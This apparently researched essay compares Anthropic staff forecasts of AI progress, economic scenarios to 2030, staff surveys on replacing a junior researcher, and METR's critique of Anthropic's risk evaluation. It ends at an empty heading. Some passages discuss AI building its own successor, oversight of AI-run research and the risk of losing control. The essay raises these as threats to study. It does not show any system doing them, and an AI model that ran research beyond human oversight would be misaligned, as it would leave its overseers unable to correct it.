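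People also do slightly better than AI agents on a later benchmark, FrontierML, which gives agents money to spend on computing and data and measures how much they can improve models on 21 machine learning tasks. Clark reports that with $10 a task, a human researcher gained 56 points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 45.4. With $200, the figures were 66.1 and 58.8. The human lead shrank from about 11 points to 7 as the budget grew, which is consistent with the model learning to use money well. That gap is small for a forecast about what will be possible by the end of 2027.

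The strongest support for the update came from mathematics. A company called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to work on a conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. By the third day the system had a complete proof, and proof-checking software accepted it. In May, Clark could cite only one interesting Erdős solution. He warned then that mathematics might be an exception, and that concern still partly applies, because software can check a proof step by step, while an AI researcher with a promising idea may have to pay for a large training run to find out whether it works.

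### The singularity speech

Five days after the update, Clark said "The singularity is here" in his Per Jacobsson lecture at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok. He used "singularity" to mean only that science is moving faster than people can follow, though out of context the line sounds far bolder than the claim in the newsletter.

In the lecture, Clark took the idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a point at which intelligence greater than our own drives progress and our existing models of the world stop working. Clark's version is easier to satisfy because it could be true while human scientists still directed all the work, if they used AI to produce proofs and designs faster than anyone could study them.

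Clark had already used similar language at Oxford in May, when he wondered how to "get my mind right with living through the singularity". His Bangkok speech to central bankers gave no date for self-training AI, and its most specific look ahead was a scenario for the American economy in 2030. The speech was a change of wording and audience, since he had already changed his forecast in a newsletter the week before.

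In the lecture, Clark added a step to the argument for an early date. He reasoned that frontier science requires creativity, and that a system creative enough for science could probably apply the same ability to AI research. He supported this with large jumps in test scores. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many fields, had risen from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had risen from 2% in November 2024 to 94%.

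His last example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. When GPT-6 Astra's answers differed from the official ones, the experts checked their own work and in several cases found that the mistake was theirs. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) noted that the Humanity's Last Exam score came from a model that could use tools, and that the 94% refers to a revised version of FrontierMath's first three tiers. The comparison with 2024 is therefore inexact, but the increases are far too large for these details to explain. More seriously, the article reported the physicists' caution that success on assigned problems had not yet led to new advances in theoretical physics by AI agents. This caution also applies to Clark's inference, because an AI in charge of its own successor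 would have to find problems as well as solve them. Finding a problem takes more judgement than solving one that an expert has chosen and knows to be solvable.

Clark also used the term "superintelligence" loosely in Bangkok. On a panel the day before the lecture, he said that his children's toys face more regulation than "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). He was making a point about regulation, not announcing that Anthropic had built superintelligence in the strict sense.

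By October, Clark was also asking for more restraint than in May, when he had treated a coordinated slowdown as desirable but unachievable. He said in the lecture that companies such as Anthropic would have to decide how much oversight to apply to research done by AI, and that people could otherwise lose control of the technology. He also said that rules would probably be necessary. Such rules would not contradict his October forecast, which concerns only what becomes possible.

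## Estimates by Benjamin Mann and other staff

Benjamin Mann worded his estimate differently in two parts of his July 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast. In the opening clip, he put the "50th percentile chance" of some kind of superintelligence at "now like 2028". In the full conversation, as transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he said that outside forecasters had moved to about 2028 and then, in a separate sentence, that even odds of some kind of superintelligence "in just a small handful of years" were probably reasonable. The producers may have cut the clip together from these two statements.

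Both versions fit a median of about 2028. But in the longer one the year comes from other people, and a small handful of years after July 2025 could mean 2027 or 2030. A month earlier, No Priors had released an interview with Mann titled *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025), so the year had at least come up before.

### Where the year came from

According to the transcript, Mann said the best available forecast was probably the one from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. But he then joked that the forecasters now said 2028 and had kept their old name because they had already bought the domain. Metaculus has no year in its name. The joke fits AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* (2025), a set of notes on another transcript of the interview,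 also gives AI 2027 as his source.

Mann therefore borrowed at least part of his estimate, so his forecast and the one in AI 2027 are not independent. AI 2027's authors have since revised their dates. Mann's endorsement still adds a little evidence, because he works alongside Anthropic's researchers and presumably would not have repeated the date if what he saw there had made it look absurd.

The date also comes from AI 2027, not from the source of the definition, Mann's economic Turing test. AI 2027 describes AI systems that automate AI research and become far more capable than people. A system could pass Mann's test much earlier, because the test requires only that employers would hire it.

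Mann gave his own reasons for expecting fast progress, relying most on scaling laws, the regular improvement in models trained with more computing power and data. He found it surprising that these have held over so many orders of magnitude, since many laws of physics don't. He acknowledged that developers had to move from scaling up pretraining to scaling up reinforcement learning to keep the trend going. He compared this to the chip industry, where people now care less about how many transistors fit on a chip and more about how much computing fits in a data centre. The comparison is reasonable, but a law is harder to refute if its supporters can change what they measure.

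He also cited the industry's spending on equipment and buildings, which he estimated at about $300 billion a year and roughly doubling annually. Three more doublings would take it to $2.4 trillion in 2028, or about 8% of current US output. If investors refused to pay that much, one of the main reasons for his date would weaken.

His point about release dates is less convincing. Companies went from releasing a new model about once a year to releasing one every one to three months by 2025, which he took as a sign of acceleration. But they could also have been dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Mann partly recognised this, since he thought the small steps explained why people kept announcing a slowdown.

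### The economic Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human through conversation. The economic version replaces the conversation with one to three months in a job. The long trial makes it harder than most benchmarks, because a system that does excellent work but then deletes a customer's records won't get the job.

For Mann's threshold, AI must pass in half of a set of jobs, measured by value. He compared the set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, and said the exact threshold doesn't matter much.

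Weighting jobs by pay affects whether an AI meets the threshold. Suppose an economy consists of one lawyer who earns $200,000 and four care workers who earn $40,000 each. An AI that passed only as the lawyer would meet the threshold, because it would cover 56% of the pay despite covering only one job in five. An AI that passed only as the four care workers would fall short, because they earn the remaining 44%.

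Physical work also makes the threshold harder to reach, because software can't bathe a patient or rewire a house. Management, professional, sales and office jobs employ about 62% of American workers. If they paid the same as other jobs, AI would have to pass in 80% of them to reach half of all pay. They pay more on average, so the real figure is lower. If they accounted for three-quarters of all pay, for example, AI would need to pass in two-thirds of them.

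Mann's alternative sign, world economic growth above 10% a year, compared with about 3% when he spoke, could come much later than a pass on the hiring test. The hiring test measures what AI can do, but growth depends on how many businesses use it, and Mann expected institutions to change slowly. He said that even after superintelligence, its effects would take time to reach the whole of society and would reach some places sooner than others. If AI passed the hiring test in 2028 but growth did not exceed 10% until 2033, his forecast would look accurate by the hiring test but five years too early by the growth measure.

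### Two researchers on white-collar work

Two Anthropic researchers gave earlier and more confident dates for something similar. In May 2025, Patel interviewed Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up reinforcement learning, and Trenton Bricken, who studies what happens inside language models, for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Douglas said a "drop-in white collar worker" was "very likely in two" years (by May 2027) and "almost overdetermined in five" (by May 2030), meaning almost guaranteed. If "very likely" means anything above 50%, his median date was earlier than Mann's.

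Bricken expected companies to automate white-collar jobs within five years even if AI progress stalled completely. He argued that they could collect data on each kind of office work and train models on it task by task, which would be laborious but cheap compared with the salaries businesses pay for the work. Douglas agreed that existing training methods would suffice, given enough of the right data.

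Both men based their forecasts on a recent success in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a computer checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works very well when checking is easy, as it is in mathematics and programming. Douglas expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more verifiable steps. He thought office work on a computer was the same kind of problem as programming, but harder to turn into tasks with a clear pass or fail.

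Patel pressed them on whether that similarity was real. Google researchers had trained a language model on two trillion words and word fragments in 2007, long before the methods that made such models useful. He wondered whether the clumsy demonstrations of AI using a computer in 2025 were equally early. He also asked whether training would slow down as tasks got longer, since the model would have to do much more work before finding out if it had succeeded. Bricken replied that people learn long tasks by practising the difficult parts, and that models could do the same once they were good enough at the basics. Douglas conceded that progress would be slower in some fields, such as biology, where an AI has to wait for cells to grow.

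Douglas also thought it highly likely that there would be far too few chips in 2027 and 2028 to run all the AI that people wanted. He said the world might get tens of millions of AI "geniuses", but not enough to double its population. So even if the drop-in worker arrived by May 2027, companies might not be able to get enough copies of it to replace most office staff.

### A longer timeline from a later recruit

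Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, has predicted a later date. In October 2025 he told Patel that he thought AGI was about a decade away. He called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, according to Fortune (2025). He joined Anthropic's pretraining team seven months later, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported.

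Karpathy may no longer hold to his estimate of a decade. The Decoder noted that AI agents that write code had recently amazed him, only a few months after he had dismissed agents' abilities. His new job was to set up a team that would use Claude to speed up research on training, a step towards the automated AI research that Clark forecasts. Anthropic hired him despite his public doubts about early dates, but he made the forecast as an outsider.

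### The economists

Anthropic's economists are more cautious, though their forecasts are mostly about employment. Peter McCrory, who leads the company's economic research, argued in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised American unemployment. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, at least not because of AI. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

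McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so they could both turn out right if the damage came after July 2027. But McCrory's evidence counts against the early part of Amodei's range. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He also found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handled every task. The main warning sign was weaker hiring of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI.

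McCrory explained the delay at Harvard in September 2026, in a conversation with Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist. A Chinese transcript appears in Zhao (2026), *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻"AI未来"*. McCrory accepted that the length of task AI can do alone was doubling every four to seven months. But by some academic estimates, the major technologies of the twentieth century took around 50 years to spread through the economy. He thought people underrated this delay, even though AI was spreading faster. Large companies keep their data in separate systems behind internal barriers. Even a very clever AI is of little use to them if it can't reach the relevant information, so they have to reorganise first.

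Economists call the resulting pattern a J-curve, because output dips while a business makes the change and rises only afterwards. Furman gave himself as an example. He had produced 900,000 lines of code in six months and had little else to show for the time, but he thought this would make him more productive for the rest of his life.

McCrory's account conflicts with Douglas's on this point. A company can use a "drop-in" worker without reorganizing, but McCrory thinks reorganizing is most of the work of adopting AI. Douglas could answer that a sufficiently capable AI would find its own way around a company's files, as a new employee does. But a new employee also learns a great deal from colleagues that isn't in the files. The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, a transcript of a June 2026 joint interview with Clark and McCrory,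 lists this tacit knowledge among the obstacles to adoption.

McCrory's team estimated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if AI takes a decade to spread fully, according to TIME. That would double the average rate since 2019. McCrory has accepted that standard economic models allow for something like a singularity if AI begins to automate innovation, but he doesn't expect AI's effects to show up in the unemployment figures soon.

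### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which models what AI might do to the American economy by the start of 2030. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks and make assumptions about how many of them AI can do, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces a person instead of helping one. They also make assumptions about how many new tasks AI creates for people and how easily displaced workers change occupation. Different assumptions produce the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios.

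| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | About 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
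| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The GDP figures come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive page that lets readers enter their own assumptions. The figures all imply the same GDP without AI, about $33.5 trillion.

In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12% of tasks and become 57% more productive at them, which is 0.45 on the economists' logarithmic scale. Labour earns 60% of income, so a rough estimate of the gain in overall productivity is 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6, or 3.2%. The full model gives 3.1%. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, and most of the remaining growth in output comes from a capital stock about 14% larger.

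The extreme scenario probably requires recursive self-improvement, and it also requires rapid adoption. The economists estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about 10% of the work it could affect. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 60% in three and a half years. Someone who accepts Clark's 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 should therefore give this scenario a much lower chance. It is also the only one of the three scenarios in which American growth passes 10%, Mann's alternative sign of superintelligence. Mann would have to expect something at least as dramatic if he applied that sign to the whole world and kept the date of 2028.

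The model leaves out much of what makes recursive self-improvement important to Clark and Kaplan. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because physical work such as experiments still slows research. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they omitted some of the feedback between research and automation, that their model can't produce a singularity, and that its estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. The model also excludes advanced robots, recessions and catastrophes. Some outside economists who read a draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment.

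The economists write that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". Each describes what would follow from certain assumptions. Turning them into a forecast requires assigning odds, and the result depends on the odds chosen. With odds of 50%, 40% and 10% for the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, the weighted average GDP would be about $36 trillion. With 20%, 40% and 40%, it would be about $39 trillion. The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults and found that about 10% had expectations in line with the extreme scenario, which does not mean that the scenario has a 10% chance of happening.

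Some journalists left out the conditions. After Clark mentioned the $44 trillion figure in Bangkok, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) called it the company's "internal forecast". The working paper carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's, and McCrory had told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the scenarios were "not predetermined".

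Saffron Huang, whom Anthropic credits with helping to originate the project, criticised AI 2027 soon after its release. According to Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the emphasis on the authors' forecasting credentials would mislead newcomers to the subject. Mann had taken his date from AI 2027 because he trusted its forecasters.

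### How much weight a spoken estimate can bear

In a conversation with Douglas, Patel asked whether an AI would be able to do his taxes by itself in May 2026. Douglas didn't think anyone could trust it to. When Patel moved the date to the end of 2026, Douglas said it depended on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to train a model for it. Later in the conversation, he thought a drop-in white-collar worker very likely by May 2027, only five months after Patel's second date. The answers don't contradict each other, since a company could decide to do the training. But tax returns are ordinary office work, and Douglas was much less certain about that specific task than about white-collar work in general.

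His forecast about programming was more accurate. He predicted that by May 2026 AI agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. He was right by the measure METR uses, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, which was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by that spring. He also admitted that a year earlier he had expected AI to be somewhat better at using a computer by 2025 than it was.

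Furman described the same pattern on a larger scale. A few years before the Harvard event, experts at a leading AI company had shown him how capable they expected models to be by 2026, and told him that many jobs would basically be gone. The models turned out even better than they had predicted, but American unemployment was 4.1%. His story is a reason to take insiders' forecasts about AI's capabilities more seriously than their forecasts about its effect on employment.

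The remarks by Mann, Douglas and Bricken are good evidence that in 2025 all three expected AI to be able to do much of today's office work within about two to five years, but they are poor evidence of the exact odds. "Very likely" could mean 70% or 95%, and a few podcast answers are too few to show how often the things a person calls very likely come true. Mann put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at somewhere between 0 and 10%, after warning that people who haven't studied forecasting are bad at judging chances below 10%.

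## What surveys of Anthropic staff found

The people quoted so far all spoke in public, and most are senior or well known. Surveys are the only published evidence that covers Anthropic's ordinary researchers and engineers. In 2026 the company asked two small groups of technical staff whether a particular Claude model could replace a junior researcher, and also asked staff how much more productive its models made them. Anthropic didn't ask in any of these surveys when staff expect superintelligence or automated AI research, and it doesn't appear to have published a survey that covers this question.

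In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 detailed interviews to learn how AI was changing their work. Shibu (2025) reported in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that AI was making the engineers more productive but also raising worries about lost skills and jobs. Anthropic used its 2026 surveys for a narrower purpose, to help decide whether a model had become capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

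### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions once a model reaches certain abilities. In early 2026, one of these thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had been using automated tests to show that its models fell below this threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they were no longer useful for this. The company relied mainly on a staff survey instead and published the results that February in its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

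Sixteen members of technical staff answered the survey. The main question was whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of work on scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and access to other programs. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

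Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered more optimistically. Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

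In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar survey of 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. This time it didn't follow up, though it suspected that doing so would again have made the more optimistic answers less optimistic.

| Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | Opus 4.6, first answers | Opus 4.6, after follow-up | Mythos Preview, no follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
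| It already can | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| At least an even chance within three months | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Less likely than that | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| Never answered directly | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 18 |

The person who never answered directly came to light only later, when METR reviewed the survey.

In each survey, five people first gave an optimistic answer, which was 31% of the first group and 28% of the second. The groups were too small to show that opinion stayed the same while the models improved. Even if the 18 people in the second group had been a random sample, their answers would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 51% of technical staff holding that view. Neither group was random. For the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and people who maintain its infrastructure, because earlier surveys had concentrated on its heaviest Claude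 users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. But people who use Claude less also know less about what it can do.

The written comments suggest why colleagues disagreed about the same model. Several thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job, since it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day with some hand-holding. They thought its tools and its grasp of context held it back, and that fixing these would take significant effort. Others complained that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and missed the effects of changes that no test covered. Someone who blames the tools can reasonably hope that three months of engineering will help, but better tools are less likely to give a model good judgement.

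Anthropic had also changed the threshold by April. A model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or greatly speed up AI progress through automation, for example by doubling its pace. The survey question was still about one entry-level researcher, so even 18 yes answers would not have shown that the model had crossed the new threshold. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on everyday use of Mythos Preview, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic later described the newer Mythos 5 as "well below the capability level of our human engineers".

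Opinion may have shifted over the summer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his account of the report the company published in August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "substantial numbers of engineers" were starting to think AI could fully replace junior employees within several months. He gave no counts, so it is unclear whether the share had grown from five in 18 in the spring.

### How much more staff think they get done

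Respondents disagreed even more about their own productivity. Their estimates of the gain with Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, or from 1.3 to eight times as much work as without AI. The median gain was 100% and the mean was 152%. If only one of the 16 respondents gave the 700% figure, the other 15 averaged about 115%. Heavy users whom Anthropic had asked about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same median but a mean gain of more than 200%. A few very high estimates can evidently raise the mean a lot, so the median is the safer figure.

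For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of about four times, compared with using no AI. A geometric mean is an average that limits the influence of a few very high answers. Anthropic said the answers varied widely. According to METR, they came from a Slack poll of 130 people, a larger group than the one asked about junior researchers.

Quadrupling the output per person makes AI progress less than four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and each extra hour of work tends to add less than the one before. Anthropic estimated that the overall pace had less than doubled, and that doubling it this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If the pace rises with a fixed power of researchers' output, that estimate implies that a fourfold uplift speeds progress up by only about 30%. In August the company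 still judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, Webull reported, and it had become less confident of this.

In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only the positive claims, so it wouldn't have noticed any contributions that staff had underrated.

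### Why these answers are not timelines

The question about junior researchers covered only Opus 4.6 with better software around it, not any later model. Someone who was sure that a new model would replace junior researchers by the end of 2026 could therefore still have answered "unlikely" in February. Many of the 11 who gave that answer may have had short timelines.

An optimistic answer doesn't imply an early date for automated AI research either. Senior people choose the problems that entry-level researchers work on and check their results, so Claude could replace every junior researcher without the event Clark forecast taking place.

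The System Card's one prediction about later models is from the company itself, which expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the entry-level threshold. Anthropic also said its case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It did not ask the 16 respondents about this prediction, so their answers can't show how many agreed.

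Respondents also knew that Anthropic was using their answers to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, whereas a podcast forecast has no such consequences.

### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, used the same survey as part of its argument that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". Anthropic asked METR to review that section. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the company's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

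One of METR's main objections was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so somebody who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as somebody who put it at 45%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

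The reviewers also thought the wording might have nudged people towards low answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed a higher level of safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems.

METR raised a similar concern about the follow-up. Anthropic had gone back only to people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only make the risk look lower. If five people had misunderstood the question, some of the other 11, whom Anthropic didn't ask, might have misunderstood it too. Employees may also feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

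METR also found a clear error in the Risk Report, which stated that "None of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question as the company meant it. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

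More fundamentally, METR argued that the survey asked about the wrong milestone. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the direction. A survey about drop-in replacements could miss this.

METR accepted the company's conclusion for reasons outside the survey. METR's own tests had found limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and the model had been publicly available for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. Anthropic had the right to request redactions and the power to veto publication of the review. It did neither, but the veto power is a reason for some caution about METR's independence.

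Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a separate reply. It did react in private, since METR produced a second version of the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Anthropic was to clarify that one respondent had never answered directly and that the question concerned only "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR still recommended using the original review, which assessed the report as first published.

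Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's reading of the Mythos Preview survey. The company had said the results were consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement. Mowshowitz argued that they were equally consistent with the opposite, as a reader's correction to his *Claude Mythos the System Card* makes clear. He was right that the survey can't rule out the model being a drop-in replacement, since five of the 18 respondents thought one was already available or had an even chance of arriving within months.

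### The trial behind METR's doubts

METR was also sceptical that staff can judge how AI affects their work at all, because of a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source software projects they knew well, and their tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%, but their tasks had taken about 19% longer with AI. METR puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points.

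An error of that size would greatly reduce Anthropic's figures. Someone who is twice as productive saves 50% of their time. If the true saving were 40 points lower, at 10%, they would be only 11% more productive. On the same assumption, a fourfold gain would shrink to about one and a half times. But the error is unlikely to carry over unchanged, because the developers in the trial used much weaker models, many of them had little practice with such tools, and Anthropic's engineers now work with AI all day. The trial is better evidence that sincere, skilled people can misjudge even the direction of the effect than of how wrong Anthropic's staff were a year later.

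Later work has not settled the matter. A second trial, covering late 2025, suggested that AI had begun to save developers time, but many of them no longer wanted to do tasks without it, which made the saving hard to measure. Surveys have tended to give larger estimates of AI's effect on productivity than experiments have. Most of the experiments are older than the surveys, though, so improvement in the models could explain part of the difference.

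### Speed and value among 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR tried to ask about productivity more carefully in a survey of 349 technical workers. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The 349 exclude ten people whom METR removed because their answers were too inconsistent.

The survey's main innovation was to separate speed from value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, while value is how much more useful a person's work is because of AI. Speed can increase much more than value when people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might spend four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Redoing that week's work without AI would take 3.9 times as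 long, even if AI made no difference to the other 36 hours. But if the website hardly matters to the project, the researcher's work is worth little more than before.

METR asked about value in three ways: how long people would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times for value, compared with three times for speed.

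METR suspects that Anthropic's staff estimate how long the tasks they now do with AI would take without it, which measures speed rather than the value of their work. If so, the fourfold gain with Mythos Preview should be compared with METR's threefold figure, and the increase in valuable work could be much smaller.

METR also asked respondents one of the value questions about past and future dates. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is an increase of about 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so the typical respondent expected growth to slow. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to a forecast, and the median answer does not suggest that AI will take over research within a year. The March 2025 figure is also similar to what the developers in METR's trial believed at about that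 time, before measurements contradicted them. Nobody measured the output of the 349 respondents, so they could be making the same mistake.

Some of the highest estimates appeared exaggerated. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check the published work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more. A fifth seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this showed an increase in quantity more than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

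The sample also has weaknesses. METR found people through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and through academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. People at start-ups and people who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the trial to distrust their impressions, or may have overcorrected.

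METR gave no separate figure for employees of AI companies, so its survey can't show whether Anthropic's staff judge their productivity differently from other technical workers. METR wants similar surveys inside the major AI companies, with the same questions, larger samples and more attention to value. It also suggests asking managers and people who study productivity, who might give less biased answers than the people doing the work.

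## What staff can see inside the company, and an outside check on it

The most favourable explanation for why Anthropic's forecasters expect fast progress is that they have seen evidence others lack. Staff use new models before the public does, and they know how much of the company's work those models do. If this evidence is as strong as they suggest, outsiders who see it should move towards their view. Anthropic published some of it in June 2026, then let METR examine far more between August and October.

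### Eight times as much code

In their June paper for Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose more steeply in 2026 as models worked for longer without help.

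Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. METR's survey distinguished gains in speed from gains in value, and these fixes probably represent a much larger gain in speed than in value.

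Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much extra research this much code implies. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old code. On that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was about as good as human code by May 2026, which supports the assumption about quality, but the code could still be less concise.

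A later company study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), followed the same employees over time. It found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase can't simply come from Anthropic hiring more productive staff. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and people couldn't keep up with the results. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

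### Tests of research judgement

Code output doesn't show whether AI can decide what to work on, the ability Clark had named in May as the main gap. Favaro and Clark therefore looked at 129 moments in early 2026 when an Anthropic researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

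The test favours the models, because it uses only moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results are reasonable evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but they don't show that it matches the researchers'.

Anthropic's agents did better when someone else had chosen the problem. In the AI safety experiment that Clark cited in May, the goal was to close the gap between training a strong model with a weaker model's supervision and training it with correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. One employee quoted in the paper described a similar division of labour, in which people have the ideas and models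 implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, which they think unlikely, progress stalls but today's AI spreads through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set the direction and judge the results. The third is full recursive self-improvement. They think the evidence suggests we are probably heading into the second, and they give no dates. A month earlier, in his newsletter, Clark had given a 60% chance of AI building its own successor by the end of 2028. The two views are compatible if the second future leads to the third within two and a half years, but the forecast in the company paper is more guarded.

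### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

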